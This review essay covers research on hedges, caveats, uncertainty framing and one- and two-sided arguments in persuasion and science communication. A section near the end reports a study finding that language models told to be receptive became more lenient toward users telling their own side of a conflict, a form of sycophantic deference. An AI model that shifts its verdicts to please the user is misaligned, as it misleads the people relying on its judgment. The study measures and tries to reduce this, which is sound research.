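### How style could affect persuasion

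A 1998 meta-analysis by Burrell and Koper found that powerless language tends to reduce persuasion and hurt the speaker's image. However, most experiments in this field varied several features at once, so an average of their results describes the style as a whole and can't be used to estimate the effect of adding a single "probably".

Experiments on hedges alone have had conflicting results. According to Oba and Berger's *How Hedges Impact Persuasion*, Blankenship and Holtgraves (2005) found that hedges made a message less persuasive, while Hosman and Siltanen (2011) found that they had no effect. Blankenship and Holtgraves compared a message containing six different hedges with one containing none, so their result doesn't show which of the six reduced persuasion.

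If powerless speech does reduce persuasion, it could do this by making the speaker seem less credible, by making the argument seem weak, or by distracting people from the content. In Holtgraves and Lasky's experiment (*Linguistic power and persuasion*, 1999), people who heard a message full of hedges, hesitations and tag questions ("isn't it?") thought less of both the speaker and the arguments, and were less in favour of the proposal. This fits the first two explanations but doesn't distinguish between them, because people who dislike a speaker may also mark down her arguments.

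Sparks, Areni and Cox (1998), in *An investigation of the effects of language style and communication modality*, presented a recommendation in writing, on audio or on video. The medium changed the effect of style on people's attitude to the recommendation, but not on their opinion of the speaker. The researchers concluded that readers weighed the arguments, while people who heard or watched the speaker relied more on their impression of the person. On this account, much of the harm from a powerless style comes from the impression it gives of the speaker, and the style matters less when people concentrate on the reasons.

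In a later experiment, however, Areni and Sparks's *Language power and persuasion* found that style influenced attitudes to an imaginary electronics product whether people read about it or watched a videotape. Essay writers therefore can't assume that hedging does no harm in writing.

If distraction is the cause, the results should differ from those expected under the other two explanations. Suppose a speaker argues for a bus lane on the grounds that the mayor likes buses. Listeners who follow this argument will probably see that it is bad. If the speaker's hesitations keep them from following it, the argument might do better than it would in a fluent speech. A loss of credibility would not help a bad argument in this way. Researchers can therefore test for distraction by presenting good and bad arguments in each style and checking whether the powerless style hurts the good ones and helps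 the bad ones.

Hesitations also seem more likely than hedges to distract listeners, since a "probably" takes little time and is part of the sentence. *The Effects of Powerful and Powerless Speech Styles and Speaker Expertise*, which varied hedges, hesitations and the speaker's expertise, reports a finding consistent with this. Expertise changed the effect of hedges on how authoritative the speaker seemed, but for people's attitudes to the message, it changed the effect of hesitations instead.

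### Where the hedge goes and how strong it is

A hedge can qualify either the data or what the writer concludes from them. In a report on a bus lane, "commutes fell by four minutes" is a statement of data, and "the lane caused the fall" is an interpretation. Britt, Durik and colleagues (2008) argue in *The Effects of Hedges in Persuasive Arguments* that hedges on data can make an argument less persuasive, and so can colloquial hedges on interpretations. One possible reason is that readers expect a writer to know her own data. If she writes that commutes "possibly" fell, they may wonder whether she measured them. Doubt about the cause is easier to excuse, particularly if she writes something formal like "the figures suggest" rather than "I sort of think".

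Oba and Berger object that this study used "probably" and "possibly" together, as if they were interchangeable. They propose that the likelihood a hedge suggests matters for persuasion, and "probably" suggests a higher likelihood than "possibly". They propose that it also matters whether the speaker presents the claim as a personal view, as in "it seems to me", or impersonally, as in "it seems".

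To test whether these properties affect real choices, they asked people online to choose one of two articles about holiday destinations to read. The first took longer to read for the same pay, but a comment from a supposed earlier participant recommended it. Each of the two experiments had 111 participants, who each saw one of three versions of the comment.

| Experiment | Comment on the longer article | Share who chose it |
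|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | "This will be a great article" | 63% |
| Likelihood | "I believe this will be a great article" | 63% |
| Likelihood | "I guess this will be a great article" | 20% |
| Perspective | "This will be a great article" | 68% |
| Perspective | "Looks to me like this will be a great article" | 63% |
| Perspective | "Looks like this will be a great article" | 44% |

"I guess" did much worse than the flat statement, and "looks like" also did significantly worse. Oba and Berger conclude that "I believe" and "looks to me like" did no harm. But with only about 37 people per version, the margin of error on a difference between two versions is around 22 percentage points, so either phrase could do moderate harm that the experiments missed. The difference between "looks to me like" and "looks like" was only marginally significant.

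Other studies in the manuscript suggest that the pattern isn't limited to these phrases. In one, 15 people judged a barbecue grill from 26 differently hedged recommendations. Hedges were more persuasive when they suggested higher likelihood or contained "I", "me" or "my". In another, 400 people rated the persuasiveness of recommendations for products such as blenders and lawn mowers on a seven-point scale. "I'd argue" and "arguably" averaged 4.91, compared with 4.25 for "it feels to me like" and "it feels like". Personal versions averaged 4.86 and impersonal ones 4.38. The first of these comparisons doesn't cleanly isolate probability, because "I'd argue" also implies that the speaker is ready to defend the claim.

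The advantage of personal hedges is surprising, because "to me" limits the claim to one person's opinion. Oba and Berger suggest that people who attach themselves to a claim seem more confident in it. Ratings of the speaker's confidence statistically accounted for the effects of both properties. In most of these studies, the same people rated the speaker's confidence and the product, so a generally good or bad impression could have influenced both ratings. The grill study avoided this problem by using a separate group for each rating, but the groups were very small.

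Oba and Berger later extended the work with Reihane Boghrati in *The Persuasive Impact of Different Types of Hedges* (2024), which combines experiments with an analysis of online reviews. According to the abstract of the published version, the reviews number in the millions, and hedging can protect people from a backlash without making them less persuasive. *Can Hedging Make You a Better Communicator*, an article in Knowledge at Wharton, from Berger's business school, reports that the advantage of personal hedges shrank when the speaker was a brand.

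### Which hedges cost the speaker

The hedges that hurt speakers most in these experiments are those that suggest the speaker has little to go on, such as "I guess". Impersonal hedges such as "it feels like" also tend to do more harm than their personal versions, and hedges on data are riskier than carefully worded hedges on conclusions. A strong personal hedge such as "I believe" seems to do little harm, and may do none. Most of the evidence for these distinctions comes from one-sentence recommendations of products and articles, which contain no argument to weigh. A weak hedge might do less harm in an essay that gives reasons, or readers might take it as a sign that the writer finds the reasons weak.

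Some of these penalties are fair, since "I guess" expresses a weaker belief than "I believe". The persuasive advantage of "looks to me like" over "looks like" is harder to justify, because a speaker can add "to me" without having better evidence. Listeners would have a good reason to reward it only if people were more careful about claims they present as their own view.

Listeners seem to consider who is hedging. In another of Oba and Berger's experiments, 527 people considered buying a used car that someone had told them was in good shape. If the speaker was a mechanic they trusted, "almost certainly" was more persuasive than "it feels like" (4.88 against 4.53). If the speaker knew little about cars, the choice of hedge made no difference (3.64 against 3.68). This makes sense, since an uninformed speaker's confidence is weak evidence of the car's condition. However, the evidence that expertise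 changed the effect was borderline (p = 0.05). In a similar experiment with restaurant servers, saying "I feel like this is an excellent choice" rather than "it feels like" helped an experienced server (5.37 against 4.53) more than a new one (4.30 against 3.97).

Yet experts can sometimes be more persuasive when they sound less sure. Scientific American's *The Upside of Uncertainty* describes an experiment in which people who thought a restaurant review was by a food critic liked the restaurant more if he sounded uncertain than if he sounded certain. The proposed explanation is that people expect experts to be certain, so an expert's doubt surprises them and they read more carefully, which helps the expert if the arguments are good. In Oba and Berger's experiments, the mechanic and the server gave no reasons for their opinions, so closer attention could not have made them more persuasive.

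## Hedging and the credibility of scientists and science news

People often expect experts to sound precise and sure, but an honest report of a study usually has to mention how far off the result could be, what the researchers did not examine, or who disputes the conclusion. Many scientists, journalists and doctors worry that the public will take these admissions as a sign of weak science, so some leave them out.

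*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes a widespread worry that admitting uncertainty reduces trust. A report by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine warned that people dislike uncertainty and may attribute it to poor science. Osman and colleagues argued that the drive for openness about scientific uncertainty "does more harm than good". Others expect audiences to reward honesty. Johnson and Slovic found that some people took a numerical range as a sign of honesty and competence, while others took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

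### Who voices the caveat

For his dissertation, *Simplifying Science*, Jensen (2007) gave each of 910 undergraduates one of five news articles about cancer research. The articles contained no uncertainty, a little or a lot, and the caveats came either from the study's own scientists or from outside scientists. Students found both the scientists and the journalists more trustworthy when an article contained more uncertainty and the study's own scientists voiced it. Caveats generally did not affect how much students learned from the articles.

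Jensen examined the same question in a 2008 journal article. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) reports that, among the 601 students in Jensen's sample, hedging raised trust but had no significant effect on perceived expertise. The students seem to have thought the scientists more honest but no more knowledgeable.

Nieman Reports' *Why Every Science Story Needs The Right Kind of Caveats* notes that Jensen's readers did not expect scientists to hedge their own conclusions, which may explain the gain in trust. Scientists have an interest in making their results look strong, so a scientist who points out weaknesses in their own work seems to be putting accuracy first. If so, the gain could shrink once readers get used to caveats. An outside scientist who raises the same weakness gives up nothing, and readers may conclude that the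 experts disagree.

Several later experiments on health news had results similar to Jensen's. According to SciCommBites' *Hitting the brakes on the hype train*, Ratcliff and Wicke found that uncertainty made a news story significantly more credible only when the study's own scientists disclosed it. Credibility was lowest when outside scientists disclosed it. Readers who like to hear about tentative research trusted the scientists and the article more when the research was presented as uncertain, while readers who prefer firm conclusions trusted them less.

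Hedging raises trust less reliably on other subjects. Hendriks and Jucks found that it had no effect on trust in climate scientists. Jensen and Hurley found that uncertainty about dioxin in sewage sludge lowered credibility, while uncertainty about reintroducing grey wolves raised it.

Jensen, Carcioppolo and colleagues also tested whether caveats make people feel hopeless about preventing cancer, which they call fatalism. In *Including limitations in news coverage of cancer research*, 1,082 people read news stories with or without caveats, and the caveats made readers less fatalistic. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, reports that a follow-up did not repeat this result. However, readers in the follow-up were less fatalistic when the main researchers voiced the uncertainty than when the story showed experts disagreeing. The effect of who voices the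 uncertainty has therefore held up better than the effect of how much uncertainty an article contains.

### Error margins, gaps and disagreements

Gustafson and Rice suspected that experiments gave conflicting results because researchers were testing different things under the name of uncertainty. They collected 68 experiments, with 38,947 participants in total, and sorted them into four types. A report on a bus lane could contain any of them:

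- **Technical uncertainty** (an error margin or a probability): "Commutes fell by between two and six minutes."
- **Deficient uncertainty** (a gap in knowledge): "Nobody has yet measured traffic on the side streets."
- **Consensus uncertainty** (disagreement among experts or between studies): "Some transport researchers doubt that the lane caused the fall."
- **Scientific uncertainty** (the chance that later work will revise any result): "Future research may change this picture."

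Most of the harm came from disagreement, which had a negative effect in 17 of the 48 publications Gustafson and Rice reviewed. Gaps in knowledge had a positive effect in six publications and a negative one in seven. They write that error margins never had a negative effect and that disagreement never had a positive one, but their list of results contains an exception to each claim. In Johnson and Slovic's 1995 experiments on chemical hazards, giving ranges raised trust but lowered perceived expertise. In a 2006 experiment on electromagnetic fields, disagreement improved people's view of the state of the science.

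Gustafson and Rice had already compared all four types of uncertainty directly in *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* (2019), which tested 2,247 Americans using findings about climate change, labels on genetically modified food and hazards from machinery. Only disagreement did significant harm, and only for climate change.

Unlike an ordinary hedge, disagreement among experts gives readers evidence against the claim. Readers who learn that some experts reject a conclusion have a good reason to believe it less if the story represents the experts fairly, but not if the journalist gives a lone dissenter as much space as a large majority. The experiments therefore don't show that readers are wrong to react to disagreement.

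### Ranges and vague statements

Van der Bles and colleagues ran four online experiments with 4,249 participants in the UK to compare expressing uncertainty in numbers with expressing it in words. In the first, 1,122 people read about the number of unemployed people in the UK, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Another also saw a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000"), and a third read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate" and that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

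Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how reliable and trustworthy the number was, and how trustworthy the writers of the report were. Without a caveat, the number scored 4.52. The range lowered this to 4.31, a difference that could be due to chance, but the sentence lowered it to 3.51. The sentence lowered trust in the writers much less, from 4.55 to 4.19, and with the range it was 4.58.

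The researchers later pooled the four experiments. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's ratings spread. An effect of -0.55 means that the average person who read the verbal statement trusted the number less than about 71% of the people who saw no caveat did.

| Outcome | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
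| Trust in the number | -0.15 | -0.55 |
| Trust in the source | -0.03 (not significant) | -0.21 |

Of the individual experiments, only the first found a significant loss of trust in the source. The fourth, a preregistered experiment with a nationally representative sample of 1,050 people, used a more divisive subject, migration from the EU. The verbal statement again lowered trust in the number, from 3.90 to 3.28, but no caveat significantly affected trust in the civil servants responsible for it. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but they reacted to the caveats in the same way as everyone else.

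The verbal and numerical caveats differed in the information they gave readers, not just in wording. The range showed that the unemployment estimate was unlikely to be off by more than about 5%, while "somewhat higher or lower" could mean 1% or 30%. Readers who trusted the number less after the vaguer caveat may have been sensibly allowing for a larger error.

In the third experiment, with 1,200 people, the uncertainty was much larger. The official estimate was that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a margin of 99,000 either way. Writing this as "116,000 (±99,000)" reduced trust by about half a point on the scale, while "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" did not reduce it significantly. Both versions contain the same information, so at least one group reacted to the format. Lower trust would have been reasonable in both groups, since the true figure could be almost twice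 the estimate or close to zero. The plus-or-minus version did not significantly reduce trust in the migration experiment, where the margin was narrower.

Single cautious words had little effect of any kind. Participants did not find a figure any more uncertain when the researchers put "estimated" or "around" before it. Writers who rely on these words to be honest about uncertainty may not be conveying it to readers.

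Van der Bles and colleagues also tested caveats on readers of the BBC News website. In October 2019, 1,531 people answered questions about an article that gave the unemployment rate as "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers who saw the range thought the figure was slightly more uncertain, but they did not trust it or the statisticians any less. The readers chose to take part, and nearly three quarters were men, so they may not represent the wider public.

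A follow-up, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, reports two more studies. In both, a statement that uncertainty existed, without any figures, made the information seem less trustworthy, and had a larger effect than a range did. It lowered trust in the source in only one study. The researchers advise against replacing a known margin of error with a general remark such as "there is some uncertainty around this figure".

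### Newer evidence and the pandemic

Gustafson and Rice counted significant results without combining effect sizes. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) combined them in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, which covers 71 studies with 62,895 participants. They treated gaps in knowledge and the chance of later revision as a single type of uncertainty.

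| Type of uncertainty | Effect on credibility | Effect on attitudes and beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in knowledge and possible revision | +0.09 | -0.05 (not significant) |
| Error margins | -0.06 (not significant) | -0.15 |
| Disagreement | -0.08 (not significant) | -0.12 |

All of these effects are small, and none of the types significantly changed what people intended to do. The negative effect of error margins on attitudes comes from only three studies and conflicts with the earlier review. The reviews may conflict partly because they classify statements differently. Guo and colleagues count statements such as "it could be somewhat higher or lower" as error margins, whereas Gustafson and Rice count the verbal statements of van der Bles and colleagues as gaps in knowledge. Guo and colleagues also did not separate the credibility of the source from that of the information, so their averages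 could hide the difference that van der Bles and colleagues found.

Uncertainty harmed credibility slightly more in health than in environmental or technological subjects, and research from the COVID-19 pandemic shows how this can happen. In the second week of April 2021, as vaccines were becoming widely available in the United States, Ratcliff, Fleerackers and colleagues (2023) gave 415 adults a news article about a study which had suggested that the vaccine protects people whether or not it gives them side effects. *Framing COVID-19 Preprint Research as Uncertain* compared a version that used words such as "shows" and "will" with one that used "may" and "could", and in which the scientists admitted that they did not know why people react differently.

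Readers of the hedged version trusted the scientists and the article less, and found the scientists less competent and the article less balanced. They also viewed the vaccine less favourably and were less inclined to get it. The effects were small, and for most outcomes they appeared only among the 40% to 56% of readers least interested in hearing about uncertain science. Neither education nor political party made a difference.

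These scientists were hedging their own conclusions, and in Jensen's experiments that kind of hedging had raised trust. Ratcliff and colleagues suggest that the subject and the timing made readers unusually alert to signs of doubt. Other pandemic experiments they review had mixed results. Janssen and colleagues found that hedging claims about masks did not affect trust in scientists, while Kreps and Kriner found that admitting uncertainty in predictions of the epidemic reduced trust in science and support for it.

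Half the articles also said that the study was a preprint, a paper released before other scientists have reviewed it. This made no difference to any outcome, even though the article briefly explained the term. When asked later what "preprint" meant, only a quarter of participants gave an answer that matched one of the researchers' definitions. A caveat can leave trust unchanged either because readers accept it or because they don't understand it.

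### When lower belief is the right response

Suppose a newspaper reports that a food "may" cause cancer, on the basis of one small study. If readers believe this less than they would have believed a report that it "causes" cancer, the hedge has worked. Gustafson and Rice would still count the drop as a negative effect, because their definition covers any significant fall in belief, credibility or willingness to follow a message. Van der Bles and colleagues accept that some of the distrust they measured was reasonable. People who had never considered that an unemployment figure could be inaccurate should trust it less when they learn this.

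This defence applies to belief in the finding but not to belief in the scientist's honesty, since she has been open about the weaknesses of her work. Ratings of her competence are harder to judge, because a wide margin of error can be a sign of a poor study or of a difficult question. An experiment that asks only whether people "trust" a story cannot separate these reactions. The experiments by van der Bles and colleagues can, at least for numbers, and their results are fairly reassuring. Vague caveats reduced trust in the number much more than trust in its source, and ranges had almost no effect on trust in the source.

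The second experiment by van der Bles and colleagues tested whether trust falls further when the uncertainty is larger. They gave 877 people the unemployment estimate alone, with a range of normal, half or double width, or with a statement that it could be "slightly", "somewhat" or "a lot" higher or lower. The amount of uncertainty had no significant effect on how uncertain people thought the number was. Trust in the number was a little higher with the smallest amount than with the middle one (4.06 against 3.75), but the largest amount did not differ significantly from either. The researchers suggest that people could not tell whether a range was wide or narrow for an unemployment figure, but that cannot explain why "slightly" and "a lot" had such similar effects. Participants seem to have reacted mainly to the presence of a caveat, which would be unfair to a scientist who reports a small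 margin of error.

The vaccine experiment by Ratcliff and colleagues was a different kind of test because its hedges concerned the link between side effects and protection, not whether the vaccine worked in general. Every version of the article also quoted a researcher as saying that a lack of side effects was no reason to worry. Readers who became less willing to be vaccinated had therefore let doubt about that link affect their view of the vaccine itself. This is the clearest sign in these experiments of a penalty that the evidence did not justify.

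Jensen varied the caveats and measured trust in people, so his design cannot show whether readers believed the cancer findings too much or too little. To test this, an experimenter would have to vary the strength of the reported study as well as the caveats. Researchers would also have to agree on how to measure readers' doubt. *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026), a review of 58 studies, found 68 different measures of uncertainty.

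The experiments by Jensen, Ratcliff and van der Bles also end before readers learn whether a finding held up. Sah and colleagues found that confident advisers lost more credibility than cautious ones when their advice proved wrong, so hedging may protect scientists most when later research overturns their result. Ratings collected minutes after someone reads an article can capture any immediate loss of credibility from hedging, but not this later benefit.

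## Acknowledging counterarguments: one-sided and two-sided messages

Anyone who argues for a claim has to decide whether to mention the arguments against it. Persuasion researchers call a message two-sided if it mentions them and one-sided if it doesn't.

Mentioning the other side is different from sounding unsure, although a scoring rubric can easily put both under "hedging". "The bus lane probably shortened commutes" is hedged but one-sided. "Fuel prices rose that year, but the bus lane clearly shortened commutes" is two-sided and contains a booster, "clearly". The remark about fuel prices gives readers another possible explanation to weigh, while "probably" shows only how sure the writer is.

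A two-sided message can also leave the opposing argument standing or answer it, as these versions of one argument show:

- One-sided: "The bus lane works. In the year after it opened, trips along the road became four minutes faster."
- Two-sided without an answer: "The bus lane works. In the year after it opened, trips along the road became four minutes faster. Fuel prices also rose that year, which keeps some drivers at home."
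- Two-sided with an answer: the same text, followed by "But on a similar road without a bus lane, trips took as long as before."

Researchers call the version with an answer refutational and the one without an answer nonrefutational.

### What the experiments found

*Testing a model of message sidedness* (Allen, Hale and colleagues, 1990) found that refutational two-sided messages were more persuasive than one-sided messages, which were more persuasive than nonrefutational two-sided messages. The effects were consistent across 17 different messages, so the result doesn't depend on one well-chosen topic. Meta-analyses by Jackson and Allen in 1987 and by Allen in 1991 found the same order.

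*Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) summarises O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis, which measured these differences. On average, refutational messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones across 42 studies (equivalent to a correlation of 0.08), while nonrefutational messages were less persuasive than one-sided ones across 65 studies (equivalent to -0.05). If the groups are of equal size, the average reader of the refutational version is more persuaded than about 56% of those who read the one-sided version, and the average reader of the nonrefutational version is more persuaded than about 46% of them.

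Combining the two kinds of two-sided message hides both effects. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reanalysed all 107 comparisons together (20,111 participants) and got an average correlation of -0.002. Someone who read only that number would think that mentioning the other side makes no difference. A rubric meant to predict persuasion has the same problem if it uses a single item for "acknowledges other views".

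Based on these averages, the bus lane version with an answer should persuade slightly more people than the one-sided version, and the version without an answer slightly fewer, but a single test could easily come out differently. O'Keefe and Hoeken estimated that 95% of new studies comparing two-sided and one-sided messages would find correlations between -0.28 and 0.27. Looking at narrower categories of message or audience seldom helped predict the result. They calculated 93 such ranges for various features of persuasive messages, and 90 included both positive and negative effects.

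The effect of sidedness is also small compared with the effect of evidence. In the same review, messages with more evidence had an average advantage of 0.225 over messages with less, and strong arguments had one of 0.19 over weak ones. A refutation may help partly because it adds evidence, such as the comparison road in the example.

A writer can raise objections and still state her conclusion clearly. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* also reports that messages were more persuasive when they stated their overall conclusion explicitly (0.10 across 17 studies) or more specifically (0.10 across 18 studies).

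### Credibility and persuasion

Lawyers disagree about whether to raise facts that hurt their client. Those in favour argue that doing so makes an advocate seem more credible. The discounting hypothesis in persuasion research is similar. It holds that audiences discount what an advocate says because they expect her to leave out whatever hurts her case, and that they discount it less if she raises the problem herself. Jensen similarly found that students trusted scientists more when the scientists voiced their own caveats.

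But seeming candid is not enough to persuade people, since nonrefutational messages, unlike refutational ones, are no more persuasive than one-sided messages. O'Keefe found this in advertising, even though advertisements that admitted a drawback without answering it seemed more credible than one-sided ones. Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis of two-sided advertising also found a gain in credibility. These findings suggest that readers can think better of an advertiser for admitting that a car is noisy but still not want the car because of the noise.

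*ChangeMyView Through Concessions* (Musi, Ghosh and Muresan, 2018) describes a 2009 experiment by Wolfe, Britt and Butler in which students evaluated written arguments. The students agreed more with texts that presented and rebutted the other side, and rated both the texts' quality and their authors higher. Adding a concession before the rebuttal did not raise the quality ratings further.

### Answering an objection the reader already has

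A refutation also helps with readers who would have thought of the objection anyway. We can use Bayes' rule to estimate how much, assuming that readers believe the facts in the argument. Suppose a reader starts out thinking the lane is as likely to work as not, and that there is a 90% chance of faster trips if it works. If it doesn't work, the chance of faster trips is 10% for a reader who can't think of another cause and 40% for one who knows about the fuel prices. Once readers learn that trips on the similar road did not get faster, fuel prices become a poor explanation, and the 40% falls to 15%.

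The table gives the reader's resulting belief that the lane works.

| Version | Reader who had not thought of fuel prices | Reader who had |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 90% | 69% |
| Two-sided without an answer | 69% | 69% |
| Two-sided with an answer | 86% | 86% |

If half the audience has already thought of fuel prices, the average belief is about 80% after the one-sided version, 69% after the version that raises the objection without answering it, and 86% after the version that answers it. This order matches the meta-analyses, and it arises even if readers don't find any of the writers more honest. The version with an answer does best if more than about a fifth of readers already know about the objection. A writer who is sure that nobody has thought of it would persuade more people by leaving it out, but she would leave them too confident.

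In this example, it matters whether readers know the objection, not whether they like bus lanes. Allen's 1991 meta-analysis tested whether an audience's existing attitude determines which kind of message works better, and found no support for this.

The example also shows when a low score for the nonrefutational version is fair. Readers who first learn about the fuel prices from that version should become less sure that the lane works. But a grader who already knows about them should find the conclusion equally well supported in both versions, because the one-sided writer only leaves the problem out. If she gives the one-sided version more points for support, she is penalizing the other writer for being candid.

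### Conceding a point to an opponent

People who firmly disagree with a message usually know the objections to it already. They may also stop listening to someone who seems not to understand their position, especially if that position rests on moral conviction. Xu and Petty's experiments, published from 2022, suggest that people with morally based attitudes are more open to a message against their view if it acknowledges their side than if it is one-sided. This result doesn't show how many of them would change their minds, since people can be open to a message without agreeing with it.

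On the forum ChangeMyView, users post a view they hold and award a delta to replies that change it, so real opponents judge the arguments. Musi and colleagues used a dataset that pairs comments that earned a delta with similar ones from the same discussion that did not. They looked for concessions in which a writer grants another user's point before making a contrasting one, as in "You have noble goals, but there are very real downsides". They searched only sentences around the words "but", "though", "however" and "while".

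An expert found 99 such concessions in winning comments and 130 in losing ones. Crowd workers labelled two other samples, with the expert settling the closest votes, and found a total of 163 in winning comments and 184 in losing ones. Concessions were significantly rarer in winning comments in one of the crowd-labelled samples, but there was no significant difference in the other crowd-labelled sample or the expert's.

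Winning comments contained fewer concessions than losing ones, but they also contained fewer of the words that can introduce a concession. They account for about 43% of the concessions the expert found and about 43% of the uses of "but" (4,403, compared with 5,908 in losing comments). The raw counts are therefore weak evidence that concessions are even slightly harmful.

Musi and colleagues suggest that concessions don't stand out on ChangeMyView because the forum's rules already require users to be civil and open to changing their minds. If so, concessions might work better where readers don't expect them. Musi and colleagues also used a program to detect concessions in Yahoo News comments. It found them in 49% of the comments that annotators had labelled persuasive and in 33% of the others. However, annotators applied that label to comments that used persuasive language or seemed intended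 to persuade, whether or not they changed anyone's mind. The program was also unreliable. In their test on ChangeMyView comments, only 38% of the concessions it reported were real.

The ChangeMyView study provides little evidence about essays because its annotators ignored the concessions most common in them, which are points granted to an imaginary opponent or to common knowledge, often introduced with "of course". The study also did not separate concessions that answer the other person's point from those that only set another point beside it. If answered concessions help and unanswered ones hurt, as the meta-analyses suggest, counting them together could again produce a difference near zero.

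Concessions often contain hedges, because both soften a disagreement, so a study that counts hedges in online debates will count many concessions too.

### Conversational receptiveness

Psychologists have studied this mixture of hedging and acknowledgement as conversational receptiveness, the use of language that shows willingness to engage with opposing views. Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020) found that its signs include hedging one's own claims, emphasising agreement, acknowledging the other person's perspective and phrasing things positively. A receptive speaker can still disagree completely. The researchers linked receptive language to greater persuasiveness and less escalation of conflict. But since a receptive reply usually has several of these features, its success doesn't show that hedging helps by itself.

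*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) examined how automated scorers treat receptive language. Many researchers worry that language models are sycophantic, meaning they defer to the user's views. Some tests for this look for validation, a positive tone or indirect wording, all of which can also make a reply receptive. The study used posts from AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. It focused on replies that said the person was at fault.

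To measure receptiveness, the researchers had a language model score replies for features such as hedging and acknowledgement, and weighted these features to match human ratings of 2,860 texts. The scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.48, better than an earlier method based on word counts (0.34) but still rough. Replies that scored higher for sycophancy also tended to score higher for receptiveness (a correlation of 0.64).

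They then had a model rewrite the human replies to be more receptive without changing the verdict. The rewrites kept the verdict in 98% of cases, but their sycophancy scores rose substantially. The tests therefore penalized replies partly for their manner, even when the replies still told people they were in the wrong.

In an experiment with 200 participants, people preferred the receptive versions. Rewriting raised the average quality rating by 1.50 points on a seven-point scale for human replies and by 0.13 for replies by language models. The human replies had more room to improve because Reddit users can be harsh and the models' replies were already more receptive. Among participants who agreed that the poster was in the wrong, the gain for human replies was larger (1.66 points), so sympathy for the poster doesn't explain the preference. Participants also expected posters to be more likely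 to listen to the receptive version, but the experiment didn't test whether posters did. Some of the gain may have come from better writing rather than receptiveness.

Isley and colleagues measured deference separately by giving a model the same conflict twice, once as the poster told it and once as a neutral third-person account. A score of 0.5 means the model blamed the poster equally in both cases on average, and a higher score means it was more lenient when the poster told the story. They then tried two ways of making models more receptive.

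| Model | Deference at the start | After an instruction to be more receptive | After writing a reply first and then revising its manner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Simply telling a model to be receptive also made its judgments more favourable to the user. Having it decide on a judgment before softening the language mostly avoided this and still made the replies much more receptive. The same order might help human writers who want to be tactful without weakening their conclusions, though Isley and colleagues tested only models. Softening could also weaken a verdict without reversing it, for example by changing "you were clearly in the wrong" to "you were slightly in the wrong".

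## Hedges in online debates and rated argument collections

Experiments on persuasion usually change a few phrases in a short message and show it to a few hundred people. Researchers can also study arguments that people wrote for their own reasons. Some collections hold thousands of scored arguments, and a program can check whether the high-scoring ones contain more hedges. This approach covers real disputes and far more wordings than an experiment can, but nobody assigned the hedges at random, so their effect is hard to separate from everything else about the text and its writer.

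### How ChangeMyView records persuasion

On ChangeMyView, a poster has to explain her view in at least 500 characters, and when she awards a delta to a reply, she has to say what changed her mind. Other readers can award deltas too, but *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) counted only those from the original poster. It covered the forum's discussions from its opening in January 2013 to August 2015. About 70% of posters in the busier discussions awarded no delta. Some of them may still have changed their views slightly, so *Change My View?* (2026) treats deltas as a conservative measure of persuasion.

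A comparison of all winning replies with all losing ones would confuse wording with topic, and with how stubborn each poster was. Tan and colleagues therefore built the pairs that Musi and colleagues later used to study concessions. For each winning reply, they chose the losing reply in the same discussion whose opening comment had the most similar vocabulary, using a measure called Jaccard similarity:

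similarity = words that appear in both comments / different words in the two comments combined

If one comment has 60 different words, the other has 80 and they share 20, there are 120 different words in total and the similarity is 20/120, or about 0.17. Common words such as "the" do not count. The researchers left out discussions with fewer than ten challengers. They also left out opening comments of fewer than 50 words, to avoid replies that only asked for clarification. They analysed 3,456 pairs and kept another 807 to test their predictions.

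### More hedges or more words

Winning replies contained more hedges than their losing partners. This was true of the opening comment and of everything the challenger wrote in that line of discussion. The researchers used a paired t-test, which compares the average difference within pairs with the amount of chance variation expected in that average:

t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √number of pairs)

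They also set a stricter significance threshold (a Bonferroni correction) because they were testing many features at once. The hedge count passed, with p below 0.0001. They wrote that hedges might signal a weak argument or might soften its tone and make it easier to accept. The raw count fits the second explanation.

However, winning replies were also longer. A model using only word count picked the winner in about 60% of pairs from the opening comment and 66% from the full exchange, compared with 50% for guessing. Longer replies tend to contain more of everything, including hedges. *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (Dambanemuya, Romero and Horvát, 2023) reports averages for pairs of challengers matched in the same way, which show how closely the number of hedges follows length.

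| Average per challenger | Losing | Winning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 305.3 | 440.8 | +44% |
| Hedges | 5.7 | 8.0 | +40% |
| Definite articles | 6.1 | 8.9 | +46% |
| Positive words | 8.6 | 12.4 | +44% |
| Negative words | 6.9 | 9.9 | +44% |
| Links | 0.08 | 0.12 | +62% |

Winning challengers used 40% more hedges than losing ones, but they wrote longer replies. Dividing the average hedges by the average words gives 1.82 hedges per 100 words for winners and 1.88 for losers. Winners also used 46% more definite articles, which are not thought to be persuasive in themselves. Unlike hedges, links were more frequent per word in winning replies.

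Tan and colleagues checked for this problem in two ways. They measured each kind of word as a share of all words, and they cut the longer opening comment in each pair to the length of the shorter one. The difference between winners and losers was significant in both checks for links, but in neither for hedges.

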